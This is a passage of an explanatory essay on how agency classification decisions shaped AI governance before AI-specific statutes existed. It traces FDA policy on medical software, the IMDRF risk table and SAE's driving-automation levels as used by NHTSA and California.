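# How Administrative Classification Decisions Set AI Governance Before Legislatures Act

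## How an agency's category acquires legal force

In administrative law, a classification decision is an official or quasi-official act that places a product, service or system in a category that carries duties, permissions or payments. Customs officers make such decisions about imported goods, and medicines regulators make them about pills. Much artificial intelligence (AI) governance began the same way. Medical regulators treated diagnostic software as a medical device, an engineering society sorted driving automation into numbered levels, and the US Commerce Department gave fast chips an export-control code. The bodies that write billing codes and insurance forms settled who would pay for AI and who would cover its failures. Most of these decisions came before any statute about AI.

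Whether a classification decision escapes public notice, and whether it binds later lawmakers, depends a lot on the kind of document that contains the category. Both are often claimed, but neither is true in every case.

### A product, a category and its duties

Suppose a country passed a Weights and Measures Act in 1962 that requires a yearly inspection and a tamper-proof seal for every "weighing instrument" used in trade. Sixty years later, a company sells grocers a camera that estimates the weight of a bag of apples from a photograph, and an official at the inspectorate has to decide whether the camera is a weighing instrument. If she decides it is, the inspection, the seal and the fines for inaccuracy apply the next morning, even though nobody in 1962 had cameras in mind. If she decides it isn't, the camera is treated as ordinary software and none of these apply. She creates no new duties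 in either case, because the Act already attaches them to the category.

The choice of category can matter a great deal even when the technology is the same. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 statute, sorts AI largely by use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) compares two AI agents, meaning language models that can operate other software, with the same underlying architecture. One screens job applicants' CVs, counts as high-risk and must pass a formal assessment of conformity with the act. The other summarises meeting notes and is subject only to transparency requirements. The right category is also not always clear. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites an expert study of 106 uses of AI, published in 2023 while the act was still a bill, in which nearly 40 percent did not fit conclusively into any risk category. Even under a statute written for AI, somebody still has to decide which category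 a product belongs in.

The inspector in the example acted under an act of parliament, as nearly all real agencies do. "Before legislatures act" therefore means before a legislature passes a statute written for AI. An older statute can classify a new product by itself. In the US, any medical device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 falls automatically into class III, the strictest class, until the Food and Drug Administration moves it (FDA, 2023). A new kind of medical software therefore has a legal category on the day its makers finish it, even if no official has looked at it.

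Old statutes fit new products badly, and agencies have some choice in how they respond. *Old Statutes, New Problems* (Freeman and Spence, 2014) found that agencies expanded their jurisdiction in some cases and deliberately narrowed it in others, paying attention to both politicians and the courts. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

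### Instruments, in order of legal force

Six kinds of document do most of the classifying. The table ranks them by how firmly each binds in law, following US practice.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Public comment first? | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | An agency, under a statute | Yes, unless an exception applies | A new rule by the same procedure; Congress can also void it |
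| Interim final rule | An agency | No, comments come afterwards | A final rule that confirms, amends or withdraws it |
| Order on a single product | An agency, usually at the maker's request | Usually not | A further order or a reclassification |
| Guidance | An agency | Not required, though some agencies invite it | The agency publishes a new text |
| Voluntary standard | A standards body, usually private | Under the body's own procedure | A new edition |
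| Filed insurance form | An insurer or an industry drafting body, which files it with state regulators | Usually not | A new filing |

Agencies make most binding rules through notice and comment, a procedure set by the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. GAO, Congress's audit office, describes the steps in *Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and states its legal authority and the substance of the proposal. The public then comments, and the agency issues a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) adds that the agency must respond to significant comments and must repeat the procedure to change or rescind the rule.

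Agencies estimate that rulemaking takes from six months to more than four years, according to *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023), and the FDA's internal average is 3.5 years. Congress can nullify a rule faster, by a joint resolution that the president signs, but GAO counts only 42 rules overturned that way since 1996, while agencies publish over 2,000 final rules a year.

The act exempts rules on some subjects from the comment stage, including military and foreign affairs, grants, benefits and contracts. An agency can also skip the stage for "good cause", when it finds the procedure impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It then usually issues an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. ACUS's *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024), from the federal body that advises agencies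 on procedure, recommends that the agency then respond to the comments in a new final rule. GAO examined 116 major interim final rules from January 2013 to January 2025 and found that agencies requested comments on 115 but never followed 64 of those with a final rule. Thirty of the 116 implemented a single pandemic loan scheme, which may inflate the share left without a final rule, since an agency has little reason to finalise a rule for a programme that is about to close. But an older count cited by Hart-Curran and Kranz, reaching back to the early 1990s, put that share at about 60 percent.

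Export-control functions have their own statutory exemption from the notice-and-comment requirement and from the 1946 act's provisions on judicial review. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of AI chips to China through an interim final rule and asked for comments on measures it had already imposed (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Other AI rules could also avoid prior notice and comment. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) says that criteria for certifying AI models would ordinarily require it, but predicts that such rules would involve military functions, foreign affairs or emergencies, each of which can be grounds for an exception.

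An order classifying a single product binds one firm at first, but the category it creates can later apply to that firm's competitors. In July 2020, Neurolutions asked the FDA to classify a device that moves a patient's impaired arm in response to electrical activity in the brain. It used De Novo classification, the US procedure that creates a new device category for a novel product of low or moderate risk. The FDA replied in April 2021 with an order addressed to the company. In January 2023, with no mention of a comment stage, the agency added the category to the federal regulations, along with the tests that any later device of the type must pass. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* explains that the first device may serve as a predicate, an already marketed device to which a later one claims substantial equivalence.

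Guidance is an agency's published reading of the law, and it is not formally binding. A notice in FDA guidance states that "should" means recommended, not required. Many firms follow guidance anyway, and Parrillo (2019), in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, examined why through interviews with 135 people in government, industry and advocacy groups. Firms that need an agency's approval before they can sell something are afraid to depart from its stated wishes. Firms under constant monitoring want to stay on good terms with the agency, their compliance officers are rewarded for caution, and an enforcement case is expensive even for a company that wins it. Where these pressures are weak, as in the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection work, firms follow guidance less. Parrillo also finds little bad faith in agencies that refuse exceptions, because when one firm gets an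 exception, its competitors complain or ask for the same. Guidance therefore comes close to a rule for a maker of medical software that needs FDA clearance, though guidance from another agency may have much less force.

Voluntary standards come mostly from private committees. US antitrust law gives some protection to standards bodies, and Contreras, writing for Competition Policy International (2019), describes a dispute over which organisations qualify. The statutory criteria are openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. Committee members get a say in the standards, which leaves out anyone who has never heard of the committee.

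The filed insurance form has the least public authority of the six because it applies only to people who buy the policy. An industry drafting body writes standard wording, insurers file it with state regulators, and the wording determines which losses the insurers cover. Even so, a business that cannot insure an AI product may find it hard to sell.

### How a category spreads

Agencies and legislatures often borrow categories instead of writing their own. The most direct method is incorporation by reference, in which a law or rule gives legal effect to a text written elsewhere. A 1995 statute, quoted in a notice on standards policy from OMB, the White House budget office, directs federal agencies to use the technical standards of voluntary consensus bodies. Agencies have done so widely. In July 2026, a database at NIST, the US standards institute, listed 20,137 incorporations of 8,502 separate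 standards.

Van Arsdale and Frazier point out that a regulation must name a particular edition of a standard and cannot automatically adopt a new one when the standards body publishes it. The NIST database includes a 1981 edition of a standard on analysing exhaust gases. Such texts can be hard to obtain. The National Archives' *Incorporation by Reference in the CFR* invites the public to inspect incorporated material at an office in Washington, by appointment. An industry portal offers free access to only some standards. Because these texts are part of the law, the difficulty of obtaining them is probably the best evidence for the claim that classification escapes notice.

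Congress has more freedom than an agency to adopt a private standard along with its future versions. Van Arsdale and Frazier give two examples. The federal definition of a "drug" refers to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a privately published compendium, and can include its future versions. A consumer-safety statute adopted a private body's toy standards and required the regulator to incorporate later revisions. In such cases, a private committee can change what federal law requires by publishing a new edition, without another vote in Congress.

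Legislatures also copy wording outright, as they did with official definitions of AI. The statute then keeps the old version even if the original author revises the text the following year.

A safe harbour protects from liability those who follow a named standard or framework, so following a voluntary document becomes the easiest way to avoid legal trouble. Categories can also shelter firms by accident. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveys eleven official and other definitions of agentic AI, meaning AI that plans and carries out tasks in several steps. It argues that regulators who reserve the term for the top two levels of autonomy create a de facto safe harbour for systems one level down, which already use tools and act without step-by-step approval.

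Governments also spread categories through what they buy. OMB's standards policy, Circular A-119, covers procurement, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 exempts rules about contracts from public comment. From 1971 the health department, which includes the FDA, took comments on such rules anyway, but Hart-Curran and Kranz report that it ended this policy in March 2025. Private contracts spread categories too. A hospital that buys only FDA-cleared software enforces the FDA's category without any official having to act.

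### The dispute over early classification

The case for letting agencies act first starts with gridlock in Congress. Freeman and Spence wrote that polarisation had made Congress less likely to update its statutes than at any time in the modern regulatory era, which leaves new technology to agencies or to nobody. They also judged agencies "surprisingly accountable" to the president, Congress, the courts and the public. The argument that agencies are faster applies mainly to orders, guidance and interim rules, which receive the least public comment beforehand, because an agency whose rules take 3.5 years on average is not quick.

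Expertise is a second ground. The Regulatory Review's *Legal Adaptive Capacity and How Agencies Respond to Change* gives as a main reason for delegation that agencies will face questions on which Congress lacks knowledge or experience. Agencies can also correct themselves. Parrillo notes that they can change guidance much faster than binding rules, though with less accountability. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, want to make revision routine for AI. They would track each system along continuous scales, such as how much decision authority it has, and move the category boundaries as systems change, much as lenders adjust the credit score they require. They concede that firms cannot plan if the boundaries move too often.

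Critics first question the agency's mandate. Jonathan Adler, writing at The Volokh Conspiracy about work with Christopher Walker, complains that agencies stretch powers an earlier Congress delegated for other purposes to cover present-day problems. The coalition that passed the old law may never have supported or even imagined the new policy. The Regulatory Review's *Institutional Gridlock* (2020) contains the rejoinder that what Adler and Walker see as a democratic deficit may simply be law evolving to suit the people it governs now. That rejoinder is persuasive only if those people can also get rid of the agency's category.

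Another complaint is about public participation. The IBM Center for The Business of Government finds that the public's ability to understand guidance, or take part in writing it, does not match guidance's importance as a policy tool. The final complaint is that classifications last. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026), a paper on robots and AI agents, warns that present choices about classification will constrain governance "for a generation". The paper offers little proof for this forecast, and it promotes a classification scheme of its own.

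Defenders assume that administrative categories are easy to revise, and critics assume they are not. This is a factual question, and the answer may vary by category.

### Lock-in and how to recognise it

Economists developed the theory of persistence to explain technology adoption. Paul David, in a 1985 article on the QWERTY keyboard, argued that typists learned the layout because offices had the machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout, until nobody gained by switching alone. W. Brian Arthur gave the process a mathematical form in 1989. In his model, a buyer values technology A at *a* and technology B at a smaller amount *b*, and each existing user of a technology adds *r* to its value. The buyer will still choose B once B's lead in users exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. From then on, even people who prefer A choose B, so B's lead keeps growing. The outcome can depend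 on which buyers happened to arrive first. In regulation, the "users" of a category are the statutes, contracts and products that rely on it.

Paul Pierson brought the argument into political science in 2000. He thought politics was more prone to the problem than markets are, because competition does less to remove mistakes, politicians focus on the short term, and the people who design institutions often make them hard to change on purpose. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which draws on Pierson, separates two terms that writers often confuse. Path dependence means that past events narrow the course of later ones, while lock-in means that a particular choice becomes hard to reverse. Sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate often contribute more to lock-in than technical merit does.

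In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classifications ranging from the international list of diseases to the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. They argued that a working classification becomes so embedded in forms, databases and habits that its users no longer see it as a choice. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) observes that companies also adapt to regulatory categories by learning to design around them, and may split or rebrand a system to stay below a threshold without making it much safer. After some years, products fit the category partly because companies designed them with it in mind.

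Applied to classification, lock-in is the degree to which an early category persists because later laws, contracts, products or institutions were built on it. The "because" matters. A category can also last because it works well, or because nobody has bothered to remove it. Four questions help to separate these explanations:

1. Did the category survive a change of government? A new administration with different aims has a motive to remove it, so survival means more here than it does in quiet years.
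2. Did a statute copy it? If so, the body that wrote the category can no longer withdraw it alone.
3. What did changing it cost? The bill may include years of rulemaking, fresh testing and rewritten contracts. This is the most direct measure of lock-in, and usually the hardest to put a figure on.
4. Did its effects outlast its repeal? Firms may go on building to a limit that no longer exists, and foreign governments may keep rules they modelled on it.

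Long-lived categories are easier to find than ones that vanished, which biases any collection of cases towards lock-in, so the failures deserve equal weight. If a new administration can easily delete a category, and a year later no contract or product still reflects it, the category had no lock-in, regardless of what the agency expected.

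## 1976 to 2016: software becomes a medical device

The US legal definition of a medical device did not contain the word "software" until 2016, but it was broad enough for the FDA to have a working policy on medical software from the late 1980s. Under the U.S. Code, a device is an "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance, implant, in vitro reagent" or similar article, or a part or accessory of one, that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or a function of the body. Products that work mainly by chemical action in the body, most of which are drugs, fall outside the definition.

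### Three classes and three routes to market

Under a 1938 act, the government could remove a device from the market only after proving it unsafe. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 added checks before sale and sorted devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). All devices are subject to general controls, such as registration with the FDA and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices can also be subject to special controls, such as a requirement for clinical data on the particular product, and class III devices need premarket approval, as Watson, Chapman and colleagues (2023) explain in *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*.

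At first, the FDA in effect treated class II devices the same as class I devices. Congress had told it to write performance standards for class II, but *FDA Regulatory Programs*, an article in the trade magazine MD+DI from about twenty years later, counts roughly 1,100 class II devices and only one such standard, for infant apnea monitors. Congress did not try to fix this until 1990.

A class II device normally reaches the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the product is substantially equivalent to a predicate. A product that fails this test stays in class III, so its classification depends on the meaning of "substantially equivalent", which Congress had left undefined. GAO's 1988 report *FDA's Implementation of Premarket Notification* described two readings of the legislative history. Under the strict reading, a product is not equivalent if it differs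 at all from a pre-1976 device in materials, design or energy source. Under the looser reading, only a change that could materially affect safety or effectiveness rules out equivalence. A program that does the job of an older instrument nearly always has a different design, so it can use that instrument as a predicate only under the looser reading.

Congress later added De Novo classification for products without a predicate. Natural Cycles, an app for tracking the menstrual cycle, entered class II this way. A competing app, Clue, then used Natural Cycles as its predicate to obtain 510(k) clearance.

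Premarket approval is the strictest route because the maker has to prove that its own device is safe and effective, and cannot rely on another device's record. FDA approved its first two computer systems for reading Pap smears in 1995, according to the summary of a public workshop on computer-aided diagnosis (FDA, 1996). FDA staff and a panel of consultants had examined the designs and the clinical tests, but the approvals covered only the rechecking of slides that a person had already examined under a microscope and judged normal.

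### Intended use decides

At the same workshop, Harvey Rudolph, an FDA official, said the first question people asked about software policy was how software could be a device. He answered that much of it is a component or accessory of a device, and that the rest would probably count as a "contrivance".

Whether software is a medical device depends far more on the maker's intended use than on what the product is called. FDA's *Mobile Medical Applications* (2015), a reissue of guidance from 2013, gives the example of an app that switches on a phone's light. If the maker sells it as a general light, it is not a device. If the maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients, it resembles an ophthalmoscope, which is used to look into the eye, and the law treats it like one. The hardware is also irrelevant. A phone app that interprets heart waveforms is similar to desktop software that does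 the same job, which the FDA regulates as an electrocardiograph. John Murray, a software compliance expert at the agency, complained in Medtech Insight's *Not Sure If Software Is A Device?* that firms came to him with hard-drive sizes and network links. He said even a "perfect engineering description" did not help him decide whether a product was a device.

The statute did not distinguish between programs that followed hand-written rules and programs that learned from data, so machine learning could fall under the FDA's authority without a new law.

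The test is weak because makers have a lot of influence over the evidence. The FDA may consider labels, advertising, and how people use a product with the maker's knowledge. But according to Evans and Ossorio (2018) in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software after 21st Century Cures*, the maker's statements tend to settle the matter in practice, and the agency has had little success proving intent from a known misuse. Firms choose their words with this in mind. Thorogood, Touré and colleagues (2018), in *Genetic database software as medical devices*, report that developers of tools for sharing genetic data avoid the word "interpretation" and call their products a "bridge" to the scientific literature.

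### A policy that stayed a draft

The definition covered far more software than the FDA could review. Rudolph told the workshop that applying every requirement to all of it would place a "tremendous burden" on the agency and on medicine. In a 1987 draft policy, which it repeated in 1989, the FDA therefore exempted whole groups of software from registration, listing and notification before sale. Watson and colleagues list four groups: general-purpose products, programs that licensed practitioners made for their own practice, programs for teaching and non-clinical research, and programs that left room for "competent human intervention".

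The last exemption covered software whose output a qualified person could check before it affected a patient. This made sense in 1989, when a program typically gave advice and a doctor acted on it. By 1996 officials thought technology was weakening that distinction. In Washington Technology's *FDA Considers Software Regulation* (1996), Chuck Furfine of the FDA's science office gave the example of a machine that would administer drugs automatically whenever a patient's condition changed.

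The FDA considered replacing the exemption with a risk-based test. Rudolph listed six possible criteria, including the seriousness of the disease, the time available for using the information, agreement with accepted medical practice, and the clarity of the algorithm. He also said that the software policy was still only a draft, and that the agency would have to write classification regulations to put exemptions into effect. By his account, firms that relied on the draft had no regulation to protect them and depended on the FDA's restraint.

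People with a product to sell or evaluate knew that the FDA was redrawing the category, and the industry followed the process closely. Executives prepared for a public meeting that September, and a trade-association official asked whether the FDA wanted to regulate health-related satellites and modems. Medical-school researchers spoke at the January workshop alongside the makers of Pap-smear readers.

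The FDA withdrew the draft policy in 2005, sixteen years after the second version, without adopting a general policy. In a 2011 draft of its guidance on apps, it explained that one policy for all software would be "impractical". It regulated particular types of software instead. In February 2011, for instance, it moved medical device data systems from class III to class I. These systems store, transfer or display readings from other devices without interpreting them.

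### Mobile apps and enforcement discretion

By 2013 smartphones had brought thousands of small developers into health software. That September, FDA guidance divided their apps into three groups. The first did not meet the definition of a device. The second met it but posed little risk, and the FDA said it did not intend to enforce the act's requirements for these apps, a policy called enforcement discretion. Only the third group, "mobile medical apps", had to comply. These met the definition, served as an accessory to a regulated device or turned the phone into one, and could endanger a patient if they malfunctioned. The agency estimated that most apps on the market belonged to the first two groups.

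An app under enforcement discretion is still legally a device. The developer has no right to the exemption, and the FDA can withdraw it by publishing new guidance, which might reasonably worry investors. For the FDA, however, enforcement discretion was an easy way to leave harmless products alone without a rulemaking for each type.

The guidance did not cover electronic health records or clinical decision support, which is software that helps clinicians decide on a diagnosis or treatment (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Mobile Medical Apps*, 2013). The FDA, the telecommunications regulator and the federal health-IT office addressed decision support in a joint report in 2014. According to *An Overview of Clinical Decision Support Software* (Friedman, 2024), the agencies held that most decision support manages health information at low risk, and that the FDA should not focus on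 it even where it meets the device definition. They reserved attention for riskier products such as computer-aided detection and robotic surgery planning.

The FDA treated data systems the same way. In June 2014 it proposed to stop enforcing even the basic class I requirements for them, as The Gray Sheet's *Software Oversight Softened* (2014) reported, and it confirmed the change in February 2015. In four years these systems had gone from the strictest class to no active regulation, without Congress passing any law on the subject.

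### An international definition and its risk table

Other countries had the same problem with software. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, set up a working group on it and published a common definition in December 2013. *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2013) uses the term SaMD for any program that has at least one medical purpose and achieves it "without being part of a hardware medical device". Software that drives a device, such as the code that controls an infusion pump, is not SaMD. A program that reads MRI scans for diagnosis on an ordinary phone is SaMD, because the scanner works without it.

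IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) added a table for sorting such software by its possible impact on patients or public health. The table combines how serious the patient's condition is with how significant the software's information is to the medical decision.

| What the information does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
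| Drives management | III | II | I |
| Informs management | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact. Each step down on either factor lowers the category by one until it reaches I.

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. It is serious if it progresses moderately, is often curable and does not normally need urgent treatment. Non-serious conditions progress slowly and predictably and need only minor treatment. The information is used to treat or diagnose when somebody will act on the software's output immediately or soon. Software drives management when its output aids a diagnosis, sorts patients by urgency or guides the next step. It informs management when it sets out options or collects information that will not trigger early action.

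A program that analyses brain images of patients with acute stroke and distinguishes a blocked vessel from a bleed falls into category IV, because the condition is critical and doctors choose the treatment based on the program's answer. Mild hay fever is a non-serious condition, so a program that only informs the doctor by listing treatment options for it is in category I.

A program's category depends heavily on how its maker describes it. In IMDRF's own examples, a program that measures a skin lesion and diagnoses whether it is malignant is in category IV, while one that photographs a lesion to supplement what a clinician already knows is in category III, though the disease is the same. A stroke program would likewise drop to category III if its maker claimed only that it flagged urgent scans. Two rules limit the maker's choice. Software for several conditions takes the highest category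 that applies, and software that lay people use for a serious condition without specialist support is treated as if the condition were critical. The software's transparency about its inputs does not affect its category.

The working group's chair was Bakul Patel, an FDA official who was also the agency's contact for its guidance on mobile apps. The other regulators came from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Japan and Sweden. National Law Review (2014) also lists four industry associations and representatives of interested companies. The list includes no patient or clinician organisations, but the IMDRF held a public consultation on the draft.

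Some people expected the table to become law. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer for device companies, said in Health Data Management's *Global Regulators, Stakeholders Draft ‘Software as a Medical Device’ Framework* that the whole point of the draft was to decide whether software belonged in US class I, II or III. Patel's August 2014 slides, *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)*, listed one goal as getting regulators to build the resulting controls into their "regulatory paths or classifications". But the final text, a month later, stated that the table was not a regulatory classification and would need further work before any regulatory use.

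The US never wrote the IMDRF's risk table into law. It still uses the three device classes set in 1976, and the FDA used the table only intermittently even in guidance. When an early draft on decision support left out the risk factors, an industry coalition complained that the agency "inexplicably abandons that international consensus" (RAPS, *Industry Raises Concerns with FDA Draft Guidance*). Friedman found the factors in the 2019 draft but little more than a passing reference to them in the final 2022 version. IMDRF (2025) still describes the table as a "possible" framework. The definition of software as a medical device (SaMD) has been used more widely than the table, probably because a shared term doesn't require anyone to change a law.

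### Congress removes some software

According to Evans and Ossorio, the definition helped prompt federal legislation even though it was not binding. Software firms took it as a sign that the FDA was about to regulate stand-alone medical software broadly, and they pressed Congress for clarification. Congress responded with section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016.

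Section 3060 removes five kinds of software from the device definition, most of which the FDA already left alone. Evans and Ossorio note that administrative software, such as billing and scheduling systems, was arguably never a device. The exclusions for wellness apps, electronic health records and data systems largely turned existing FDA policy into law, but they do not cover software that interprets data for diagnosis or treatment. Watson and colleagues, some of whom worked for a company that sold software treatments, also found the exclusions close to the guidance on mobile apps.

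The fifth exclusion, for clinical decision support, was less settled. It applies only if the software meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from in vitro diagnostic devices, or patterns and signals from other acquisition systems.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, whether about one patient or general.
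3. Its purpose is to support a health care professional, or make recommendations to one, on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

The first criterion kept the FDA's existing policy. The agency had long regulated software that highlights suspicious areas on mammograms, and Rudolph had placed computer-aided diagnosis at the high-risk end in 1996. The second has a partial precedent in the FDA's old view, described by Thorogood and colleagues, that software doing the work of a textbook or library needs no regulation. The third limits the exclusion to tools for professionals, so programs that advise patients directly don't qualify.

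The fourth criterion resembles the "competent human intervention" exemption that the FDA had withdrawn eleven years earlier, a comparison Thorogood and colleagues also make. The old exemption required only that a clinician have an opportunity to step in, but the statute also requires that the clinician be able to see why the software recommends what it does. A program that warns of a drug interaction can cite the drug's label, but one that has learned from thousands of patient records which people benefit from intensive care has no such source. Evans and Ossorio question whether the FDA could tell if such a program's explanation was good enough.

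Congress did depart from recent agency policy on risk. The 2013 guidance, the 2014 joint report and the IMDRF table all based their distinctions on how much harm a faulty product could do, but none of the four criteria mentions harm. The stroke program remains a device because it analyses images and so fails the first criterion. A low-risk program also remains a device if it does not show the basis for its recommendations. But a program that shows the basis for its advice is exempt on the face of the statute if it recommends drugs for a life-threatening infection from recorded symptoms and a published guideline. The IMDRF table would put that program in category III or higher.

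Section 3060 followed earlier FDA policy closely on four of its five exclusions and only in part on the fifth. For those four, the agency's choice not to regulate became a limit on its powers. The FDA can no longer reverse the policy alone for administrative software and wellness apps. It can restore device status for health records, data systems and decision support by a final order, but only after finding that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) sets out how the FDA had to amend its guidance on wellness products, mobile apps, off-the-shelf software and data systems. The result was a kind of lock-in of the exemptions, but the earlier policy may not have caused it. The software industry pressed both the FDA and Congress for light regulation, which could explain both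 the policy and the statute.

Congress also kept the old reliance on intent. Evans and Ossorio point out that, under the statute, the maker of decision-support software only has to intend for it to explain its recommendations to a doctor, even if it fails to do so. The FDA has since had to interpret the four criteria. In 2022 it interpreted "medical information" in the second criterion narrowly, which the law firm Cooley objected to in *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023). In January 2026 the agency issued two new versions of its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*.

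## 2013 to 2026: levels of driving automation

The medical categories came from governments, but those for driving automation came mostly from SAE International, a private body formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. Its committees of volunteer engineers, many from carmakers and their suppliers, write standards for vehicles. Regulators have since used SAE's numbered levels to decide who needs a permit and who must report a crash.

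The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, published a set of levels first. Its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*, from May 2013, defined levels 0 to 4. At level 3 the driver could hand over full control under certain conditions but had to take it back when prompted, and at level 4 the car drove the entire trip.

The legislatures of Nevada, California and Florida had acted even earlier, passing laws on self-driving cars, as *NHTSA Maps Strategies for Driverless Car Safety* (2013) noted. According to Fortune (2016), California's governor signed his state's law at Google's headquarters in September 2012, and the law required the motor vehicle department to write the detailed rules. NHTSA's statement was largely a warning to the states. Laurenza reports in *NHTSA's Drive For Automated Vehicle Safety* that the agency strongly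 recommended allowing self-driving vehicles on public roads only for testing.

SAE published its standard J3016 in January 2014, with six levels that drew on earlier German categories. In September 2016, NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* replaced the agency's own 2013 levels with SAE's. NHTSA could drop its levels with little disruption because they existed only in guidance and few other rules relied on them.

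### Who steers, who watches and who takes over

| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system can't continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System does both | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A person, when the system asks |
| 4 | System | System | System |
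| 5 | System | System | System |

A level 0 car may still sound a warning or brake in an emergency. Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is level 1. A level 4 robotaxi may be limited to one part of a city and to good weather, limits that SAE calls the operational design domain. A level 5 car could go anywhere a competent person could drive.

The most important legal distinction is between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 car may steer itself for an hour, but the driver is supposed to brake if it fails to detect a parked fire engine. At level 3, the system is supposed to detect the fire engine, and the driver can look away until the system signals the driver to take over. A court or regulator deciding who was driving therefore reaches a different answer at level 2 than at level 3.

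Carmakers assign a car's level based on the role they designed for the driver, not on a test, much as the maker's intended use determines whether software is a medical device. Two cars could handle the same journey equally well, but one would be level 2 and the other level 4 if only the first maker expected the driver to keep watching. SAE did not write the levels for legal use, and in its 2014 summary it called them "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal".

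### The letter to Google

In November 2015, Google asked NHTSA how it could certify a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks by testing but does not approve cars before sale. Many of the standards mention a "driver", which the regulations define as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", and Google's car would have no such occupant.

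NHTSA (2016) replied in February that it would interpret "driver" to mean the self-driving system. It reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". It also accepted that the system, rather than a person, could operate the controls and receive the view behind the car, and agreed that no standard expressly requires a steering wheel.

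NHTSA refused most of what Google needed in practice, partly because of the standards' wording. The brake standard requires drivers to activate the brakes "by means of a foot control". NHTSA remarked that the system has neither feet nor hands, but said an interpretation cannot override plain language. Google had the same problem with turn signals, which need a "manually operated control", and with headlamp switches, which under the standard are meant to be worked by a driver's hand or foot.

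NHTSA also lacked suitable tests for the car. It could not check whether a dashboard warning was "visible" to a computer. Its rear-view test depends on the position of the driver's eyes, and its stability test measures the angle of the steering wheel. So even where NHTSA agreed that the system was the driver, it said it could not treat the car as compliant until it had written new tests through rulemaking. In the meantime, it invited Google to apply for exemptions.

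The new interpretation of "driver" therefore did little for Google, because a driver's duties were still written for someone with a human body. NHTSA also limited the interpretation to Google's design and said the agency could change or revoke it.

The letter went through no public comment procedure, but Reuters covered it within a week. Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx called the interpretation "significant", but added that manufacturers still had to prove their cars met federal standards. IndustryWeek's *Google Car Could Be Its Own Driver* described the reply as "a green light of sorts", which overstates the approval given how much NHTSA refused.

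### State permits and crash reports

States license drivers and vehicles, so they had to decide which cars needed special permission. California's rules, as revised in 2018, incorporated J3016 by reference and limited the state's autonomous-vehicle permits to levels 3 to 5. Uber had already contested the permit requirement in December 2016, when it put self-driving cars on San Francisco streets without a permit. It argued that the cars only provided driver assistance because an employee monitored each one at all times. The motor vehicle department disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber later applied for a permit.

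The federal government tied a binding crash-reporting duty to the levels in June 2021, when NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01 to 108 companies. NHTSA used its investigative powers, so it did not have to seek public comment first. The companies had to report serious crashes if a level 2 system or an automated driving system, meaning levels 3 to 5, had been in use within 30 seconds of the crash. They had to report minor crashes only for levels 3 to 5.

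In about the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving level 2 systems, 273 of them in Teslas. NHTSA warned that it had no mileage data for comparison and that cars which automatically send data to their maker produce more reports, so the figures do not show that Teslas were more dangerous.

Donald Trump's new administration kept the order in April 2025, with plans to remove unnecessary requirements (Transportation Today, *NHTSA unveils automated vehicle framework*). Tesla had opposed the order, and Reuters reported in December 2024 that Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping it. The amended order, in force since June 2025, keeps the line between levels 2 and 3 but loosens the reporting duties. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report a level 2 crash only because a vehicle was towed away, and for levels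 3 to 5 they can leave out minor crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage.

### What Tesla gains and loses at level 2

Tesla sells a driver-assistance package under the name Full Self-Driving. In letters to California's motor vehicle department in late 2020, the company classed its city-driving software as level 2 and said it expected the software to stay at that level when it reached the general public. Tesla therefore needed no autonomous-vehicle permit for it and did not have to file the yearly reports in which permit holders list how often a human took over from the system. It could sell the software to ordinary customers across the country, and they remained responsible for watching the road.

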